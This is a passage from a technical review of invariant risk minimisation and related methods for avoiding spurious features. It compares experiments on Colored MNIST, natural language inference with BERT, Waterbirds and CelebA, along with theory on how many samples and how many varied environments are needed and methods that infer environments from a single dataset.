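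Choe and colleagues varied how much the environments differed on Colored MNIST. IRMv1 did better than chance once the colour's error rates were at least 0.05 apart, and improved steadily as the gap widened. They also let the digit's error rate vary between environments, while keeping the colour's rates 0.1 apart. A gap of 0.05 in the digit's rates did no harm, but at 0.1 IRMv1 fell to about chance, presumably because neither feature was more stable than the other. Bae and colleagues, by contrast, found that differences of up to 0.05 hurt IRMv1.

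### From a toy task to real language

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. Large datasets for this task contain shortcuts, such as negation in the second sentence, which often indicates a contradiction whatever the first sentence says. *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (Dranker, He and Belinkov, 2021) tested IRMv1 on three versions of the task, each more realistic than the last.

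In the toy version, each sentence is a single letter, and the first implies the second if they match. An extra letter added to the second sentence indicates the right answer 80 per cent of the time in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other. At test, it always indicates the wrong answer. ERM scored 0 per cent and IRMv1 scored 100 per cent.

The second version used real sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 examples, with an added artificial marker that matched the label 70 or 90 per cent of the time. The models were fine-tuned from BERT, a pretrained language model. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and its reference model was trained without markers.

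| How often the marker matches the label at test | ERM | IRMv1 | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 93.5 | 92.3 | 90.0 |
| 33 per cent | 85.2 | 87.2 | 89.3 |
| Never | 79.2 | 83.5 | 88.9 |

When the marker never matches the label, IRMv1 closes 44 per cent of the gap between ERM and the reference. Both methods now fall between the extremes of the toy task. ERM gains less from the marker, because the sentences alone allow about 90 per cent accuracy and the marker only 80, while IRMv1 still relies partly on the marker. Practical IRM also fails in the two-bit model when the invariant feature is the stronger one, but nobody has shown that the same mechanism is at work in BERT.

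The third version used shortcuts already present in the data. On examples where a guess from the second sentence alone would be wrong, IRMv1 raised accuracy from 62.6 to 65.1 per cent, but it lowered accuracy from 84.5 to 82.6 per cent on examples without the shortcut. For a different shortcut, the number of words the two sentences share, its score on misleading examples rose from 62.7 to 64.1, with a standard deviation of 3.9 between runs. IRMv1 did no better than ERM on two separate challenge sets. Some of the remaining errors may not be due to shortcuts, because human annotators also disagreed more often on the misleading examples.

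### Size, prevalence and strength

Dranker and colleagues then varied, one at a time, the size of the training data, the *prevalence* of the shortcut (the share of examples that contain it) and its *strength* (how often it indicates the right label).

Training set size had the clearest effect with natural shortcuts, where ERM did better than IRMv1 on small sets. For shared words, IRMv1 overtook ERM only at the largest size, about 245,000 examples. With the artificial marker, IRMv1 matched or beat ERM at every size but became less stable as the data shrank.

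IRMv1 also improved as the shortcut became more common, and with the artificial marker it overtook ERM only at high prevalence. For these experiments, the natural data allowed only about 134,000 training examples for the shortcut in the second sentence and 87,000 for shared words. Dranker and colleagues suggest that only examples containing the shortcut reveal its instability. If so, a rare shortcut acts like a smaller sample, because most examples contribute nothing to the comparison.

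Stronger shortcuts hurt ERM more than IRMv1. With stronger natural shortcuts and about 150,000 examples, most IRMv1 runs clearly beat ERM. But some runs in the prevalence and strength experiments collapsed to near-chance accuracy, even on the training data. A user could detect and discard these runs without any test data, but that wouldn't restore IRMv1's advantage on small datasets.

These experiments only partly support the sceptics. They show that the penalty can work in a large pretrained model, but that tens of thousands of examples may not be enough to make it reliable. A fully fine-tuned BERT has more than a hundred million parameters, so sampling noise and a perfect fit to the training data are both possible reasons for the unreliability.

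### Do the benchmarks test the right thing?

Defenders of invariant learning reply that many benchmarks lack the conditions a penalty needs in order to help. IRM should in theory have no advantage when only the inputs change between environments, and there is little to compare when the environments don't overlap. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves noted in the first version of their paper that Colored MNIST is the only one of their seven datasets where the environment clearly changes the relation between image and label. They also asked why anyone should expect a network trained only on photographs to recognise cartoons.

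*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) goes further and treats ERM's failure as necessary for a benchmark for spurious features. This requirement makes sense for testing whether a method can remove such features, since there is little to remove if ERM succeeds. Results on these benchmarks are less useful for deciding whether to use the method, because someone with a new dataset doesn't know beforehand whether ERM will fail on it.

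A benchmark can also have the wrong environments. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original IRM code on another coloured version of MNIST, in which each of two labels came in two colours. In one design, the first colour of each label made up 60 per cent of its images in one environment and 40 per cent in the other. IRM did no better than ERM, although a model trained on grey images worked perfectly. If the two labels shared no colours, this result would be expected, because colour would identify the label in both environments and no invariance penalty would discourage a model from using it.

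### Pretrained networks

Pretraining has since made some of these benchmarks too easy. On the photographs and drawings of PACS, ERM scored 85.5 per cent in DomainBed. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) trained a linear classifier on features from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. With the largest version of CLIP, ERM on the pooled data averaged 98.59 per cent, as did a method that also used information about each image's source.

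Such a score may not mean that the network can handle unfamiliar images, because CLIP's training data could include similar ones. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) therefore proposes a harder evaluation with 33 datasets. It also warns that naively applying older invariance methods to CLIP can cause catastrophic forgetting, where training on a new task destroys earlier learning. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) finds that CLIP needs a diverse mixture of image types in its training data to generalise well. Pretraining may thus reduce the need for a penalty by supplying some of the variety that a small training set lacks.

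The most favourable recent results for IRMv1 come from *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, which keeps the pretrained language model DistilBERT frozen and trains only a linear classifier on its output. The paper combines three text datasets with three ways of creating a shortcut: the label produces the shortcut, a hidden cause affects both, or the selection of examples links them. With the shortcut reversed at test time, IRMv1 beat ERM in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. It lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data resembling the training set.

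Another of its experiments used much smaller training sets, with as few as 1,000 examples per environment. The task was to identify which of two professions a short biography described. Gender matched the stereotype for the profession 99 per cent of the time in one training environment, 80 per cent in the other, and never in the test data. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, accuracy rose from 43.4 per cent with ERM to 78.8 per cent with IRMv1. The gain was less reliable for some pairs, such as disc jockeys and paralegals, where it was 6.6 points with a standard deviation of 13.2.

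A feature that carries real meaning is harder to remove without reducing accuracy. In another experiment, the researchers inserted the names of two actors into film reviews, one mostly into positive reviews and the other mostly into negative ones. A moderate penalty raised test accuracy from 73.9 to 74.5 per cent. A penalty ten times stronger made the model much less sensitive to misleading names but reduced accuracy to 70.4 per cent.

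The results on the biographies show that IRMv1 can work with a few thousand examples, whereas Dranker and colleagues saw it become unreliable even with many times more. The biography environments were designed to differ strongly, and the linear classifier had only 768 inputs, which left it little capacity to memorise the training data. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* leaves open whether the gains would survive fine-tuning of the whole language model.

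## More samples or more varied environments

Anyone with a fixed data budget must choose between labeling more examples from familiar sources and finding sources that differ more. More examples from the same sources will help if the problem is sampling noise, but not if the environments hardly differ. Zhou and colleagues put sample size and environment diversity into one formula, so the two can be traded off against each other.

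### A measure of diversity

In their model, an input has $d$ dimensions. The invariant features $X_{\text{inv}}$ take up $k$ of them and have the same distribution everywhere. The spurious features take up the other $d-k$. Write $m_j^e(x)$ for the average of the $j$th spurious feature in environment $e$ among examples whose invariant features equal $x$. The diversity is

$$\gamma = \sqrt{\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_j \big(\max_e m_j^e(X_{\text{inv}}) - \min_e m_j^e(X_{\text{inv}})\big)^2\Big]} .$$

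For given invariant features, the formula finds the spurious feature whose average changes most between environments, squares that change, and averages the result over inputs.

The sharpest results concern a special case where the label is a linear function of the invariant features plus noise, and the spurious features are effects of the label:

$$X_{\text{sp}}^e = \mu^e\, Y + \eta^e .$$

Here $\eta^e$ is Gaussian noise and $\mu^e$ holds one coefficient per spurious feature. Only $\mu^e$ changes between environments, and $\gamma$ is the most that any one coefficient differs between two environments. If $\mu^e$ is the same in every environment, the environments are identical, and we learn nothing by comparing them, however much data we have.

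A positive $\gamma$ is not enough, because it only records the feature that varies most. In the earlier example of grass and fences, coefficients of 3 and 1 in one country and 1 and 3 in the other give a $\gamma$ of 2, but the sum of the two features still looks invariant. To catch such cases, Zhou and colleagues use the matrix

$$\mathcal{F} = \sum_{e<e'} (\mu^e-\mu^{e'})(\mu^e-\mu^{e'})^\top .$$

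Its smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}(\mathcal{F})$, measures how much the environments vary in the direction where they vary least. It is zero for these two countries, and adding a third country with coefficients 1 and −3 raises it to 7.7.

With $|\mathcal{E}|$ environments, the differences between them span at most $|\mathcal{E}|-1$ directions, so covering all $d-k$ spurious directions takes at least $d-k+1$ environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same count for IRM. Covering these directions identifies the invariant features, except at exceptional parameter values. Fewer environments can be enough if the spurious features vary in a more restricted way.

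### The sample threshold

When the environments do cover every direction, with $\lambda_{\min}(\mathcal{F})$ at least proportional to $\gamma^2$, the critical number of samples per environment is

$$n^* = C_0\,\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2} .$$

The product $k(d-k)$ is the number of parameters needed to specify a $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space. The constant $C_0$ depends on the noise and on how correlated the features are. With fewer than $n^*/2$ samples per environment, every method's worst-case error is above some fixed level. With more than $2n^*$, some method has an expected squared error of order $k(d-k)/(n|\mathcal{E}|\gamma^2)$.

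The inverse square arises for the same reason as in the two-bit model, where the standard error of a difference shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Each example adds evidence against a nearby wrong subspace in proportion to $\gamma^2$, and the total evidence must exceed the number of parameters.

If there are seven features and four are invariant, then $k(d-k)=12$ and four environments are enough to cover the spurious directions. The table gives the threshold as a multiple of $C_0$.

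| Diversity $\gamma$ | Environments | Samples in each | Samples in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 12 | 48 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 48 | 192 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 48 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 24 | 192 |

Halving $\gamma$ quadruples the number of samples needed. Doubling the number of environments halves the number needed in each, so the total is unchanged. Once every direction is covered, a new environment that differs no more than the existing ones helps only by adding examples. An environment that doubles $\gamma$ cuts the total requirement to a quarter, so it is worth adding if it costs less than collecting the other three quarters of the samples.

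The formula can compare two plans but can't give a sample size, because nobody knows $C_0$ for a real dataset. The proof assumes that the data are linear and Gaussian, and that the measure of invariance rises steadily as a candidate moves away from the right subspace.

### Tests on synthetic data

Zhou and colleagues tested the trade-off on synthetic data, usually with 4 environments and 20 features, 4 of which were invariant. They varied one factor at a time and scored each method by the share of its selected features that were truly invariant.

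| Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity from 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Samples from 200 to 2,000 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Invariant features from 8 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 10 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Picking 4 of 20 features at random gives an average score of 0.20, so at the lowest diversity the selection was probably no better than chance. Increasing diversity brought the largest gain, but the comparison is uneven. By the formula, a sixfold rise in $\gamma$ has the same effect as 36 times as many samples, while in the second row the samples increased only tenfold. The second row also started from a much better score, which left less room for improvement.

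The theorem doesn't strictly cover these tests either, because it requires 17 environments when there are 16 spurious dimensions. Four environments were enough because each feature was either wholly invariant or wholly spurious, which leaves only 4,845 possible sets of four features to choose from instead of a continuum of subspaces.

### Colored MNIST with 500 examples

Zhou and colleagues varied the diversity of the training environments in Colored MNIST by changing how much the colour's error rate differed between them. The table shows test accuracy in per cent at a difference of 0.4. The fourth column is for a method that receives the colours as input but explicitly suppresses them.

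| Training examples | ERM | IRM | Colour suppressed | Grey images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0 | 72.0 | 74.5 | 82.0 |
| 2,000 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 91.5 | 93.0 |

IRM's gap to the grey-image network shrinks from 10 points to 2, which Zhou and colleagues read as a sign of the predicted threshold. But ERM's gap also shrinks, from 13 points to 3, even though ERM doesn't compare environments, so most of the improvement must come from learning to recognise digits.

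These accuracies are also far higher than those in earlier experiments. In the 2021 sweep by Ahuja and colleagues, IRM had an accuracy of about 23 per cent with 1,000 images. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) reports 21.3 per cent for IRM and 27.2 per cent for ERM after training on 5,000 images from each of two environments and testing with reversed colours.

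Part of the explanation is that Zhou and colleagues' dataset has fewer wrong labels than the original. In the original, flipped labels keep a network that sees only grey images from doing much better than 75 per cent. Their grey-image network reached 93 per cent, so at most about 7 per cent of their test labels can have been wrong. Recognising the digit therefore works much better than in the original, which makes ERM more likely to learn it.

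Cleaner labels can't explain the whole difference. In the 2021 version without flipped labels, IRM reached only 57 per cent with 1,000 images, compared with 90 per cent for Zhou and colleagues. Their colour clue was probably weaker in training or less misleading at test. A weaker clue in training is likely, because when colour's error rates differ by 0.4 between two equally large environments, colour can be right at most 80 per cent of the time in the pooled data, compared with 85 per cent in the original task. Zhou and colleagues don't state the label noise or the test colours, so the cause remains uncertain. But their results can't show that 500 examples are enough for IRM on the original task.

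### An advantage at zero diversity

IRM beat ERM even when the environments had the same colour error rate. With 2,000 examples, IRM scored 83.5 per cent overall and 61 per cent in the worst group, compared with 82.0 and 54 per cent for ERM. This is also puzzling because, in theory, environments with identical distributions give IRM no information that ERM lacks.

Two finite samples from the same distribution differ by chance, so the penalty is not exactly zero, but those differences carry no information about which feature is spurious. Variation between runs probably doesn't explain the worst-group result, since the gap is about five times its standard error over five runs. The penalty may instead have acted as ordinary regularisation, as it seems to have done in the small confounded regressions of the 2021 sweep. Tuning may also explain the result, because IRM has more settings to adjust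 than ERM, and Zhou and colleagues don't say how they chose them.

Whatever its source, this advantage has to be subtracted before the rest can be credited to diversity. The next table shows worst-group accuracy (%) from low to high diversity.

| Data | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 54 → 76 | 61 → 84 | not reported |
| CelebA | 76 → 89 | 82 → 90 | 85 → 91 |
| Waterbirds | 68 → 84 | 74 → 86 | 79 → 87 |

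Accuracy is higher with higher diversity in every cell, and Zhou and colleagues take this as support for their theory. But ERM gains almost as much as IRM on Colored MNIST and more than IRM on the other two datasets. IRM's lead grows by one point on Colored MNIST and falls from 6 points to 1 on CelebA.

The reason is that raising diversity also changed the pooled data. On CelebA and Waterbirds, "high diversity" means reducing the shared spurious bias from 0.9 to 0. On Colored MNIST, it means that the colour error rates in different environments are 0.8 apart. Colour is then wrong at least 80 per cent of the time in one environment and, with two environments of equal size, nearly useless on average, so any method will rely on it less.

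This is still good news for someone collecting data, because pictures of cows on sand help ordinary training too, whether or not anyone records which country they came from. But it also makes these tables weak evidence for the claim that invariant learning needs diversity to compare environments.

### Seventy-five observations against a hundred

*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) separates the two effects more cleanly. Its method treats each predictor as either invariant or spurious. An invariant predictor helps determine the label through a single coefficient shared by all environments. A spurious predictor is an effect of the label and has a separate coefficient in each environment. The method computes the probability of each role given the data, so its output includes the uncertainty about which predictors are invariant.

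Their first experiment had ten predictors and added environments one at a time. The second environment was identical to the first, and the third reversed the sign of every spurious coefficient. Three environments with 25 observations each (75 in total) gave better results than two identical ones with 50 each (100 in total). A pooled Bayesian regression gained little from the extra environments, so the benefit here came from comparing them.

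In the same experiment, identical environments gave poor results at every sample size only when a single predictor was invariant. With two or three invariant predictors, the method could find them from identical environments if the sample was large enough. The model assumes that the label's causes are independent of one another, whereas its effects are correlated because they share a cause. With at least two causes, this difference is visible in a single distribution. With only one, there is no other cause for it to be independent of, so it looks like another effect. As in the earlier results on identifying causes from one distribution, assumptions about how the data arose can replace varied environments, but only if the assumptions are true.

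A harder test added four irrelevant predictors and kept 50 observations per environment. A refined version of the method recovered exactly the right set of predictors in 35 per cent of runs with two environments, 90 per cent with four and 95 per cent with six. The total sample grew with the number of environments, so this test doesn't separate their effects.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of the true set approaches 1 as data accumulate. The proof assumes a linear Gaussian model, environments of comparable size, and spurious predictors that depend on the label strongly enough to outweigh their dependence on the invariant predictors. If some predictors are irrelevant, several sets are equally valid, and the prior's settings affect which one the method ranks highest.

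The results were less clear-cut on real measurements of protein signalling in human immune cells, with 707 to 927 samples from each of 14 experimental conditions. Precision, the share of selected predictors that were correct according to a network of known causes, ranged from 0.20 to 0.82 across eight proteins, while invariant causal prediction selected no predictors.

### The same 2,000 samples in more environments

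Behnam and Wang came close to testing the tradeoff between more samples and more environments by dividing 2,000 synthetic samples among two, three, four or five environments.

| Environments | Samples in each | Correct structure (%) | Accuracy in a new environment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 71.5 | 74.3 |
| 3 | 667 | 89.0 | 84.2 |
| 4 | 500 | 96.5 | 85.1 |
| 5 | 400 | 97.0 | 85.4 |

The second column of results refers to the kind of invariance to impose, which the method tries to identify first. It considers three candidates for what stays the same across environments: the distribution of the features, the distribution of the features given the label, or the distribution of the label given the features. The last is IRM's condition. The method measures how badly the learned features violate each candidate and puts most of the penalty on the one they violate least.

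Going from two environments to three improved both results greatly, even though each environment lost a third of its samples. A fourth still helped to identify the structure. Three environments needed 5,000 samples to reach at least 95 per cent on this measure, so adding one more environment helped about as much as adding 3,000 samples. A fifth added almost nothing. The researchers designed their environments to differ from one another, which real sources may not do.

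They also reduced diversity directly, on data where inputs and labels influence each other and none of the three candidate structures is exactly right. As their diversity measure fell from 1.0 to 0.05, the method's accuracy in a new environment fell from 73.9 to 57.2 per cent and ERM's from 61.2 to 50.2. The method chose the same structure throughout, but that consistency can't be evidence that the choice was correct, because no candidate fits.

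Behnam and Wang's guarantees require that one of the three structures is true, that environments act through hidden confounders, and that the distributions behind all three candidates vary. They also chose the penalty weight by accuracy in the test environment. On Colored MNIST their method had the highest accuracy of the five they compared, but at 45.2 per cent it was below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They attribute IRM's poor result there to its imposing the wrong invariance. However, the gap between IRM and ERM is smaller than the standard error over five runs, and IRM had worked on the standard version of this task with 25,000 images per environment, so a shortage of samples explains the result at least as well.

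### Few environments, each with many changes

A different kind of environment can reduce the number needed. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) prove in *Beyond identifiability* that about $\log d$ environments are enough to recover $d$ hidden factors and the causal relations between them. They assume that the observed data are a noiseless linear mixture $X = BZ$ of the factors $Z$, and that an intervention in each environment switches several factors off completely. It can be unknown which factors are switched off, but for every pair, one environment must switch off the first and not the second, and another must do the reverse.

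When a factor is off, it contributes nothing to the data, which then occupy a smaller subspace. Among the environments where a given factor is on, every other factor is off at least once, so their subspaces share only the given factor's direction. Repeating this for each factor recovers the mixture one column at a time. Few environments are needed because each can have half the factors off. Six can separate 20 factors, since there are 20 ways to choose three environments out of six and each factor can be on in a different three.

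Lee and colleagues also bound the error for finite samples. With $n$ samples in total, $p$ observed variables and at most $r$ active factors in an environment, the average error in a column of $B$ is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{r\log(pn)}{n}} .$$

Halving the error therefore takes about four times the data. Recovering the causal graph requires the weakest causal effect to exceed a similar quantity, with $d^2$ in place of $r$. It also requires undisturbed data at two noise levels whose ratio differs from factor to factor.

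Their number is so much smaller than $d-k+1$ because switching off a factor leaves an exact gap in the data, whereas changing a correlation leaves only a difference to estimate. The condition is plausible for laboratory experiments that disable several genes at once, but half of the hidden factors are rarely constant in data from camera traps or hospitals. The paper's main text contains proofs but no experiments, so it is unclear how well the method handles noise in the mixture.

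### When computing time is the limit

For other problems, neither more samples nor more varied environments would help, because finding the invariant features takes too much computation. Zhou and colleagues found that searching every set of features in their synthetic data needed up to 27 times fewer samples than the best fast method. Such a search is easy with 4,845 sets but infeasible with thousands of features.

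They also prove a result under the assumption that some prediction problems have a few relevant variables hidden among many, which exhaustive search can find from a moderate sample but no fast algorithm can. Adding one spurious feature turns such a problem into an invariant-learning problem with as few as two clearly different environments. Any fast method that found the invariant direction would also solve the original problem, so under the assumption no such method exists. Related conjectures about finding hidden groups in random networks make the assumption plausible, but Zhou and colleagues don't claim that those conjectures imply it. In their construction, the spurious feature is easy to detect, and all the difficulty lies in finding the predictive one. The result applies to specially built worst cases and gives no reason to expect the same barrier in photographs.

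### What to measure before collecting more

To estimate how diverse the environments are, Zhou and colleagues recommend first training an ordinary ERM model. For each feature in its last layer, they compute the correlation with the label in every environment and take the difference between the highest and lowest values. The median difference across all features is their estimate of diversity. It was 0.12 and 0.45 in the low- and high-diversity versions of Colored MNIST, 0.18 and 0.38 for CelebA, and 0.22 and 0.42 for Waterbirds. If the estimate is small, they advise looking for more varied environments before collecting more samples.

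A small dataset can make this number falsely reassuring. With 50 examples from each of two identical environments, features unrelated to the label would have a median range of about 0.13 by chance. With four such environments, the median range would be about 0.28, higher than any of the low-diversity values above.

The remedy is to shuffle the environment labels many times, recompute the estimate each time, and see whether the real value differs clearly from the shuffled ones. Behnam and Wang propose separate checks of this kind for shifts in the inputs, in the inputs given the label, and in the label given the inputs, which is the shift IRM depends on. If no check finds a shift, they advise using ERM. With few samples, though, the test may have been too weak to detect one.

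The median can also miss colour-dependent features. If only a tenth of the features respond to colour, the median will be close to the chance level however much the colours vary, so the largest ranges are worth checking too. But a large range doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. Suppose a cause has variance 1 in one environment and 4 in another, and the label equals the cause plus noise of variance 1. The correlation between cause and label is 0.71 in the first environment and 0.89 in the second, although the relation between them is the same in both.

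The measurement should be taken on ERM's features, before invariant training. During one IRM run on Colored MNIST, the estimate fell from 0.040 to 0.011 while worst-group accuracy rose from 71 to 84 per cent, because the network was discarding the colour. A low value during invariant training is therefore a good sign and does not mean that more environments are needed.

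## Whether environments can be made from a single dataset

Many datasets do not record where each example was collected. If someone pools pictures from several countries and discards the country labels, the differences between countries remain in the data, and an algorithm might recover them. Several methods therefore split a single dataset into artificial environments. The main objection is that a split helps only if information from outside the data indicates which feature is spurious.

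### Splitting by a model's mistakes

The best-known method is EIIL, from Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*. It works in three steps:

1. Train a reference model on the pooled data, usually with ERM.
2. Keep that model fixed and search for the split into two environments that makes its IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
3. Train a new model on the two environments, using IRM or another method that needs environment labels.

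In the second step, each example $i$ gets a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$, and the search adjusts these probabilities to increase the slope of

$$\tilde R^e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell(w\cdot\Phi(x_i),\,y_i)$$

with respect to the dial $w$ at 1. Every example contributes its own slope, so the penalty is largest when the positive slopes are all in one environment and the negative ones in the other. With the logistic loss, an example's slope is negative if the reference model gets its label right and positive if it gets it wrong. The search therefore separates the model's correct answers from its mistakes.

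Suppose the reference model uses only the colour in the pooled two-bit data, where the colour is wrong 15 per cent of the time. After the split, the colour is always right in one environment and always wrong in the other, while the digit is wrong 25 per cent of the time in both. For the best colour-only predictor, the squared slopes add up to 1.46, compared with 0.0098 in the original environments, a difference large enough to detect even in a small sample.

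EIIL has not recovered the original environments here, but the same split also works on data from a single source, where IRM alone would return the ERM predictor. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) applied EIIL to one Colored MNIST environment and reports that this makes invariant learning possible. The assumption that the reference model relies on the spurious feature provides the information that would otherwise come from having multiple environments.

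Where that assumption holds, the results are good. On Colored MNIST, Creager and colleagues reached a test accuracy of 68.4 per cent without environment labels, compared with 65.5 for IRM with those labels and 13.8 for ERM. On Waterbirds, they passed the inferred environments to GroupDRO and raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3 to 78.7 per cent, compared with 84.6 for GroupDRO with the true group labels. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6 to 67.0 per cent, but they tuned every method on worst-group validation accuracy, which requires some group labels.

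### One dataset, two histories

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that pooled inputs and labels are not enough to identify the invariant features without further assumptions. Their example has the same error rates as the pooled two-bit data. Suppose there are 4,000 examples, half from each of two environments, and nobody knows which environment each example came from. The table gives two possible splits, with a plus sign between the counts for the two environments.

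| Digit | Colour | If the digit is invariant | If the colour is invariant | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 1,200 + 1,350 | 1,360 + 1,190 | 2,550 |
| right | wrong | 300 + 150 | 240 + 210 | 450 |
| wrong | right | 400 + 450 | 340 + 510 | 850 |
| wrong | wrong | 100 + 50 | 60 + 90 | 150 |

If the digit is invariant, it is wrong 25 per cent of the time in both environments, and the colour's error rate falls from 20 per cent in the first to 10 per cent in the second. If the colour is invariant, it is wrong 15 per cent of the time in both, and the digit's error rate rises from 20 to 30 per cent. The pooled data are identical in the two cases, so no algorithm can tell them apart, just as with a single environment. With the environment labels, IRM would find the right feature in each case. Lin and colleagues also prove more generally that any such distribution could also have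 come from environments with different invariant features.

The feature EIIL selects as invariant depends entirely on its reference model. If that model predicts from the colour, it makes 600 mistakes. The digit is wrong in a quarter of those cases and a quarter of the rest, so the digit looks invariant. If the model instead predicts from the digit, it makes 1,000 mistakes, and the colour looks invariant because it is wrong in 15 per cent of both the mistakes and the rest.

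To test this, Lin and colleagues built MCOLOR, a counterpart to Colored MNIST in which the colour is invariant and the digit is spurious. The table gives test accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Environment labels | Colored MNIST | MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| ERM on the invariant feature alone | no | 72.1 | 85.0 |

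ERM relies on colour on both datasets, and EIIL ignores it on both. Only IRM, which uses the environment labels, does well on both without anyone specifying which feature to use.

Creager and colleagues found the same dependence by varying the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST. With more than 20 per cent flipped, ERM learned the colour, and EIIL matched or beat IRM. With less than 10 per cent flipped, ERM learned the shape and performed well, but EIIL failed. When they replaced the reference model with one hand-coded to use colour, EIIL worked at every noise level. They acknowledge that their theoretical result requires knowing the spurious feature or having a model that extracts it.

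### Making the reference model more biased

Even on a suitable dataset, a reference model can fail by fitting the training data too well. ERM reached 100 per cent training accuracy on Waterbirds, which left EIIL no mistakes to use in separating the examples into environments. Creager and colleagues got better results on this dataset with reference models they had not fully trained. They suspect that networks learn easy features such as background colour first.

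FEED, short for "frustratingly easy environment discovery", builds on this idea. It starts from a random split into two equal environments and trains a reference model on the first one only, with the loss

$$\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label and $q$ is a positive constant. Compared with cross-entropy, this loss multiplies each example's gradient by $p^q$. With $q=0.7$, an example at $p=0.9$ keeps 93 per cent of its gradient and one at $p=0.1$ keeps 20 per cent, so training concentrates on examples the model already finds easy. After each pass through the data, FEED compares the model with a copy that gives the opposite answers. Examples that the model predicts better go into the first environment, and the rest go into the second. The first environment gradually fills with examples that fit the shortcut, and the model never trains on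 those currently in the second.

In its developers' tests, FEED had higher test accuracy than EIIL on Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA. FEED makes the reference model more likely to rely on an easy feature, but it still assumes that this feature is spurious. On MCOLOR, where colour is both easy and invariant, FEED would presumably discard colour, as EIIL does.

### A dataset without counterexamples

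All of these methods need examples in which the spurious feature predicts the wrong label, and a small dataset may have none. In Waterbirds, about 5 per cent of the training images show a bird on the wrong background. A random sample of 50 images would contain two or three of these on average, and would have an 8 per cent chance of containing none. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, so a sample of 50 has a 56 per cent chance of containing none of those.

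Suppose the colour matches the label in every training example. Then for any subset $S$ of the data in which a colour $c$ occurs,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{colour}=c,\ S] = c .$$

A predictor that uses only the colour therefore has zero loss and satisfies the IRM constraint under every possible split. A reference model that relies on colour makes no mistakes, so EIIL's second environment is empty, and so is FEED's once its model has learned the colour. A human who knew that colour was spurious couldn't find a useful split either, because splitting only sorts the existing examples. They could still remove the colour from the images or collect new images.

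A few counterexamples make a useful split possible but not reliable, because a large network can simply memorise them.

### Splits that ignore the labels

Liao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Decorr*, object that splitting by mistakes works badly on noisy data, because two examples with identical inputs can end up in different environments just because their labels differ by chance. Their method, Decorr, looks only at the inputs. It searches for a subset in which the features are nearly uncorrelated, since a model trained there is less likely to use one feature as a substitute for another. Each of the $n$ examples gets a weight $w_i$ between 0.1 and 1, and the weights minimise

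$$\sum_{i,j}\big(r_{ij}^{w}-\delta_{ij}\big)^2 + \lambda\Big(\frac1n\sum_i w_i-\frac1k\Big)^2 .$$

Here $r_{ij}^{w}$ is the weighted correlation between features $i$ and $j$, $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, and $k$ is the number of environments. The second term keeps the subset from becoming too small. Each example joins the new environment with probability $w_i$. The method repeats this procedure on the remaining examples until only the last environment is left. For images, it uses features from a trained network.

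If a dataset is split into environments using only the inputs, the environments differ only by covariate shift, where ERM and IRM have the same target. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the split therefore changes nothing. It can help only when the model or sample is limited or training is imperfect.

A limited model can benefit from splitting a single dataset into environments. In one experiment, Liao and colleagues fitted a linear regression to a label that also depended on the product of three features. They selected the training examples so that a spurious feature tracked the label, and reversed this relation in the test data. The squared test error was 2.24 for ERM, 2.36 for IRM on a random split and 1.85 for IRM on Decorr's split.

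The next table gives error rates in per cent from their experiments on real and semi-real data. The stock task is to predict from financial indicators whether a share price will rise over the next year. The last column shows IRM with environments that the researchers defined: calendar years for stocks, the original environments for Colored MNIST, and a split by whether bird and background match for Waterbirds.

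| Data | ERM | Random split + IRM | EIIL | Decorr + IRM | IRM, defined environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks, one training year | 46.8 | 46.6 | 49.0 | 44.0 | not applicable |
| Stocks, three training years | 45.0 | 46.0 | 49.0 | 44.0 | 45.9 |
| Colored MNIST, 10% flipped labels | 43.3 | 40.2 | 77.0 | 34.9 | 30.2 |
| Waterbirds | 25.8 | 23.0 | 27.4 | 22.7 | 22.4 |

Random splitting is the most useful comparison because it uses no information about spurious features. On Waterbirds it achieves nine tenths of Decorr's improvement over ERM, so most of that gain does not come from how Decorr chooses its environments. The stock results with one training year are better evidence that this choice matters, since random splitting barely helps there, but an error rate of 44 per cent is still close to guessing.

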